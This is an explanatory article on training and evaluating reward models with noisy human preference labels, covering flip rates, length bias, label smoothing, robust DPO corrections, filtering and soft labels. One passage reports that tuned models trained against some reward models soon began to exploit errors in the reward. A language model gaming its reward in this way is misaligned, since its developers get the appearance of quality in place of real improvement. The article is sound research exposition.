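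Many of the pairs that readers care about most are among the closest. The top two models in the November 2026 text ranking are 7 points apart. If the top fifteen were evenly spaced over their 34-point range, almost half of the pairs among them would be within 10 points. AutoEval is good enough for the use Arena suggests, choosing which of many candidates to test with people, but there is no evidence yet that it can put the top models in the right order.

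A high correlation with human votes also doesn't rule out a bias that the reward model learned from those votes. If visitors reward length for its own sake, AutoEval will probably do the same and match their ranking closely. A separate risk is that the reward model may misjudge a new model's answers if their style was rare in the training votes, and until people vote on the new model, its AutoEval score depends entirely on those judgments. Even a few hundred human votes on the new model would help, because Arena could use them to measure the reward model's average error on that model and correct the score.

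## Training reward models on noisy labels

AutoEval uses a reward model to rank finished models, but developers more often use one to train a new model. Errors in the votes can then affect every answer the new model writes.

For each labelled pair, the developer trains the reward model to reduce the loss

ℓ = −ln σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here d is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other, and σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability of that label. As in an Elo update, each training step pushes d upwards in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model gave to the opposite label. If labels on similar pairs split 84 to 16, the opposing pushes from the two labels balance when σ(d) is 0.84 for the majority label, which makes d 1.66.

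Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training. Label errors therefore affect the loss in the same way in both methods.

### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how many held-out labels it predicts. If voters reverse a share ε of those labels at random,

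measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy.

If a random 16% of the test labels are flipped (ε = 16%), a perfect reward model scores 84%. A model that scores 67% is actually right 75% of the time, and a true improvement of 5 points raises the measured score by only 3.4 points.

A reward model's maximum accuracy at predicting individual votes is lower when people disagree mainly about certain items than when disagreement is spread evenly, because the best possible guess matches only the larger share of votes on each item. If two people agree 73% of the time on average, the maximum is 84% when every item splits 84 to 16. It is 73% when people are unanimous on 46% of the items and choose at random on the rest.

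A reward model trained on noisy labels can still predict labels better than another person can. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 161,000 labelled pairs. The smaller model matched about 67% of the held-out labels, whereas 50 people who judged a selection of the held-out pairs matched 56.1%. People add their own random errors to those already in the labels, while a model trained on many votes averages out much of the random error in its training labels. The model also learns the labellers' habits, so errors that follow a learnable pattern don't lower the highest accuracy it can reach in predicting labels.

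### Errors that shrink scores and errors that teach the wrong lesson

Suppose careful voters would all agree on which answer is better, and the better answer is longer in half the pairs. Two sets of labels each contain 16% errors, but in one set most of the errors favour the longer answer.

| | Uniform errors | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate when the better answer is longer | 16% | 2% |
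| Flip rate when the better answer is shorter | 16% | 30% |
| Points the model learns to give for being better | 1.66 | 2.37 |
| Points the model learns to give for being longer | 0 | 1.52 |
| Accuracy on test labels with the same errors | 84% | 84% |

The accuracy is identical, but the second model gives the longer of two equally good answers an 82% chance of winning. A language model trained on its scores will learn to write longer answers, and more labels of the same kind won't prevent this.

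Uniform errors only shrink the differences between scores. A developer can partly compensate during reinforcement learning by weakening the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its starting point, because training depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty.

### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels, corrupted 5% to 50% of them, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the result with DPO. When the error rate was below 30%, each 10-point increase in it lowered the tuned model's win rate against its untuned version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% errors but made it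 worse with 50%.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given error rate, uniform errors did about as much damage as errors concentrated on close pairs. But none of the three kinds of error they tested favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't cover the second column of the table above.

Reward models looked more robust in another 2024 study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin). It reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy. Retained accuracy understates the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, as expected if label errors mostly shrink the scores.

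Wu's 2026 experiments show both effects. Reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. The average score difference halved with 16% of labels reversed for this model and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters. Most of this is the shrinkage expected from uniform flips, which should halve the difference at about 25% for close pairs and 19% for pairs that split opinion 90 to 10.

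More worryingly, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random flips contain no information about length, so the model probably tended to favour long answers from the start, and the labels did less to override this as they became noisier. Even with half the labels reversed, which left nothing to learn, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Uniform errors are therefore more harmful in practice than the formula implies.

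A reward model's own scores can also fail to show the damage from noisy labels. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. With half the labels reversed, the model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones. Yet the noisy model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

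These flips came on top of the errors already in HH-RLHF. Wu estimates the existing error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. But if the two groups were equally reliable, that level of agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. In that case, reversing 30% of the labels would make about 40% of them wrong.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested labels that also record how strong a preference is. Replacing half of them with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, from 84.3% to 75.7%. The models in all these experiments are far smaller than the leading ones. Wu's larger model tolerated more flipped labels than the smaller one, so the exact thresholds may be different for leading models.

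### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two simple remedies change the loss and leave the labels alone. Both assume that every label has the same flip rate. Label smoothing uses

(1 − ε) × ℓ(as labelled) + ε × ℓ(reversed),

whereas the unbiased correction that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived uses

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(as labelled) − ε × ℓ(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

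The formulas look alike but have opposite effects. Suppose every careful reader prefers the short answer about the sky, but voters reverse 16% of their votes. The model scores the short answer 1 point higher, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the short answer wins. The table shows the loss when the label favours the short answer, and how strongly each kind of label pushes the score difference up or down.

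| Loss function | Loss, correct label | Push from a correct label | Push from a reversed label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | +0.27 | −0.73 | +0.11 |
| Label smoothing | 0.47 | +0.11 | −0.57 | 0.00 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.08 | +0.50 | −0.97 | +0.27 |

With error-free labels, the plain loss would push by +0.27. The unbiased correction gives the same push on average, although individual labels push harder in both directions. Smoothing has already stopped pushing at 73%, even though careful readers all agree, because it adds more uncertainty to labels that already contain errors.

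Both methods need an estimate of ε. Suppose careful voters would split 90 to 10 on a pair, so that 77% of the noisy labels favour the better answer. With unlimited labels, the model would settle on these probabilities:

| Assumed ε (true value 16%) | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 77% | 77% |
| 8% | 73% | 82% |
| 16% | 68% | 90% |
| 20% | 66% | 95% |
| 25% | 64% | no limit |

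If the estimate of ε is too low, some of the shrinkage remains, and if it is too high, the unbiased correction overshoots. Above about 23%, the formula gives a target probability over 100%, so the score difference grows without limit. This can happen even with a correct estimate if each item has one vote and the model is flexible enough to memorise it, because the gradient that raises the score difference never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.24, for a single label. Smoothing is safer in this respect because it stops raising the score difference for a single label once the model's predicted probability of that label reaches 84%.

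With enough data, neither method changes which answer scores higher, because a share above one half stays above one half in both columns. The methods can restore the scale of the scores or limit memorising, but they can't remove a preference for longer answers.

The correction also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified type of model, that a flip rate of ε multiplies the bound on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 16%, the bound is 1.47 times as large, and compensating for this takes about 2.2 times as many labels, the same factor as when confirming a win rate. Their proof assumes that ε is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation. In their tests with added flips, the unbiased correction did better than both plain DPO and smoothing.

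Newer results are unfavourable to smoothing. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on a standard dataset without adding any errors. Across 21 combinations of model and benchmark, smoothing won an average of 46% of comparisons with plain DPO and did worse in 18 of the combinations. Wang and colleagues (2024) were more positive. They concluded that smoothing reduces the harm from noisy labels if the developer can identify which labels are noisy. They also found that it helped on the clearest pairs by keeping the model from relying on surface patterns.

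The evidence on the unbiased correction is harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues tested a method called rDPO, which is Chowdhury and colleagues' name for the unbiased correction. It won 79% of comparisons on one dataset and 45% to 49% on three others. But Cho and colleagues cite a different paper for rDPO, so they may have tested another method.

Real flip rates also vary between pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a small network to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. But as with the sky item, a single round of votes isn't enough to distinguish a high flip rate from a close call, so the estimate depends on assumptions built into the network about which pairs are error-prone.

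### Removing or reversing suspect pairs

Other remedies try to find the bad labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the models' score differences between the preferred and rejected responses. The average contradicted the label for about a quarter of the pairs. A new model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages did worse than chance on held-out labels, and reversing the training labels fixed this.

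GPT-4's verdicts on held-out pairs followed the same pattern, agreeing with the label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs whose averages most strongly supported their labels, 54.4% of those with an average near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 whose averages most strongly contradicted them. The researchers then trained language models with two reward models that used reversed labels for the 10% of pairs with the lowest averages. GPT-4 judged that these language models beat the ordinary one on 59% to 66% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 6% to 10%. On helpfulness prompts, they won 20% to 28% and lost 16% to 20%, so most of the benefit was in harmlessness.

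Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, removed pairs whose two answers had similar scores. Using the best 60% of the data raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate against the answers that HH-RLHF's labellers had preferred from 80% to 90%. Using half the data raised a Mistral model's win rate from 64% to 75%. Random subsets did not improve Llama 2's win rate and improved Mistral's by less than half as much as the selected data did. The researchers report the best of six subset sizes, which should inflate the result by only a few points with 512 test prompts.

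Because this filter ignores which answer a label favours, it doesn't really detect errors. It drops close calls and keeps labels that the scores strongly contradict. Gao and colleagues' filter appears to have worked the same way. It discarded more than half the data but still helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It did nothing against uniform flips. Its scores also came from the model that had defined the right answers, and no one collecting real preferences has such a model.

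During training, Cho and colleagues' method compares each pair's score difference with a running average and uses the result to divide the pair's weight between three possibilities: the label is correct, the label is reversed, or the responses are tied. Depending on these weights, it reinforces the label, reverses it, or pulls the two scores together.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, as judged by another reward model. It gained almost nothing on two datasets that were already fairly clean. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in those two datasets, it won 72% and 70% of comparisons with plain DPO trained on the same labels. A useful correction should help more when labels are noisier, as this one did, but the researchers reversed the labels in a way that the method was built to detect.

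### Whether filters remove errors or disagreement

The main objection to these methods is that a label can look wrong because the item is hard or the voter is in a minority. Let p be the probability that a careful voter would give the label in question. The probability that the label is an error is then

ε(1 − p) / [ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p].

Suppose the error rate ε is 16% and the scores imply a probability p of 30% that a careful voter would choose the labeled answer. The label then has a 31% chance of being an error and a 69% chance of being a careful vote from the minority. Reversing a label is more likely to correct it than corrupt it only when p is below 16%, so a filter that drops every label the scores contradict will remove many careful votes.

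Dropping the labels that disagree with a reward model and training a new model on the rest exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose 70% of readers prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. The first model learns to predict a 70% chance that a reader will prefer the short answer. If the votes for long answers are then dropped because they disagree with the model, only votes for short answers remain, and the next model learns to predict that readers always prefer short answers.

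In diagnostic tests, Cho and colleagues found it hard to tell labeling errors from difficult pairs. They reversed labels on difficult pairs and measured how often their method rated a reversed pair as more likely to be mislabeled than an untouched one. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 59% when 30% of the labels were reversed but only 29% when 5% were, which means it usually rated the untouched pair as more likely to be mislabeled when errors were few. In the 5% case, it treated 26% of all pairs as probably reversed. Some of these may have been real errors in the original labels, since an independent reward model's predictions differed from 23% of those labels on a held-out sample. On a separate test with 20% of labels reversed, the method scored 73%.

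The method was also poor at detecting human disagreement. On MultiPref, it gave the tie option an average weight of 8.1% for unanimous pairs, 9.0% for divided pairs and 10.0% for pairs that most annotators called a tie. With more than 10,000 pairs, these differences are statistically significant, but they are far too small to identify a contested pair.

The evidence for filtering is that the resulting models usually win more comparisons. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences, fewer than 40% got the same verdict every time. So the filter did remove close or contested items, and the trained models still improved. This is plausible because a single vote on such an item contains little information.

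But GPT-4 also judged those improvements, and because its preferences are fairly consistent, its judgments can't show whether the model now serves users who disagree with the majority worse. Filtering also stopped helping when less than about 50% to 60% of the data was kept, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the model learning an oversimplified preference. In MultiPref, where 39% of pairs had diverging preferences, a filter that strict would probably remove many of those pairs.

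In conflict with the other results, Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm. If "smallest" includes negative differences, this contradicts Wang and colleagues, who improved their model by reversing such labels. If it means close to zero, those labels were nearly random, and reversing them should have done little harm. Someone should repeat the test before anyone collecting labels concludes that errors on hard pairs do the most damage.

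### Keeping the split in the label

A collector with several votes per item can train on the split itself. If a share q of voters prefers the first answer, the loss becomes

−q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d)),

where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. For the sky item, q is 0.6 and the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.41. A majority label would instead push the difference up without limit, as if all 100 voters had agreed.

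A soft label keeps the voters' errors along with their tastes. Training on it is mathematically the same as training on each vote separately, so soft labels are not a reason to buy repeated votes.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained on soft labels, reward models trained on majority labels, and two models that predict both a score and a spread for each answer. The table gives the accuracy of each approach with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

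| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Score and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Score and spread with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Reward models trained on soft labels predicted human preferences slightly better than those trained on majority labels, but results on RewardBench were mixed. Soft labels had a clearer advantage in the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. On PPE-P, the model trained on MultiPref had an average squared error of 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25, a lower error than the majority-label model's. Soft labels didn't always beat that baseline either, since the HelpSteer3 model trained on them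 had an error of 0.267.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

An ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by giving two answers similar scores. It therefore treats two equally dull answers like a pair that people either love or hate. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer an average score r and a spread s, and sets

P(first answer wins) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

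A single vote share can't determine all the unknowns in the formula. A score difference of 1 with a combined spread of 1 gives a win rate of 84%, and so does a difference of 2 with a combined spread of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling every score and spread leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't establish the scale.

Their remedy is to add two fixed quality thresholds, called anchors, and label whether each answer exceeds them. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1, and an answer has a 90% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 30% chance of exceeding the upper one. On a normal curve, its average score is then 1.28 standard deviations above the lower threshold and 0.52 below the upper one. The thresholds are 2 points apart, so the standard deviation is 2/(1.28 + 0.52), or about 1.1, and the average score is about 0.4.

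The anchored version in the table took its labels from a strong language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It improved RewardBench accuracy by 4 to 9 points over soft labels. On PPE-P, it gained half a point with one dataset and lost about one point with the other. In reinforcement learning, the anchored models improved steadily, while those with majority labels or an unanchored spread soon began to exploit errors in the reward.

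It isn't clear that the spread caused the improvement. The other methods in the table received no labels from DeepSeek, and extra labels from a stronger model could improve an ordinary reward model too. A fair comparison would give both models the same labels. Setting the average spread to 1 could also fix the scale.

The meaning of the spread is also uncertain, because the anchor labels record one judge's scores, not a range of human opinions. A large spread may show that the model can't predict DeepSeek's rating, even if people agree about the answer. Still, when Fang and colleagues picked the best of several answers, they chose better ones by subtracting part of the spread from each score.

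### Checking a remedy

A collector can test any of these methods on a few hundred items drawn at random from the same source as the training data, kept out of training, and given many votes each. A test with 200 items and 20 votes on each needs 4,000 votes. The voters should be the people the model is meant to serve.

Items on which at least 15 of the 20 votes agree can be used to test accuracy, because random errors barely limit the score a model can reach on them. On the other items, the collector should compare the model's predicted probability with the actual split. The split on a single item is uncertain by up to 11 percentage points, but averaging over groups of about 50 items reduces the uncertainty to less than 2 points. If a remedy improves accuracy on the clear items but the model predicts 90% where people split 60 to 40, the remedy has removed real disagreement along with the errors.

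The same items can be used to test a filter. The collector draws one vote per item at random, treats it as the training label and runs the filter. If most of the removed labels contradict a large majority, the filter is mostly removing errors or rare tastes, and asking the same people to vote again can help distinguish errors from rare tastes. If most come from items that divided the voters, the filter is mostly removing disagreement. Removing the same number of labels at random gives a baseline.

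Two hundred items are too few to detect a small gain in accuracy. If the old and new reward models choose differently on 10% of items, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gain would have to be about 7 points to have a 90% chance of being detected. With 1,000 items and five votes each, a gain of about 3 points would have the same chance, but five votes give a rougher measure of how voters split on each item. The collector should choose ε or the filter's threshold on separate data, since picking the best of several settings on the test items would inflate the result.

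The collector can check for a bias towards longer answers that the voters share by adding pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other and counting how often the reward model scores the padded copy higher. The collector should also be able to see the effect in the language model by comparing the length of its answers before and after training and asking new voters which ones they prefer.
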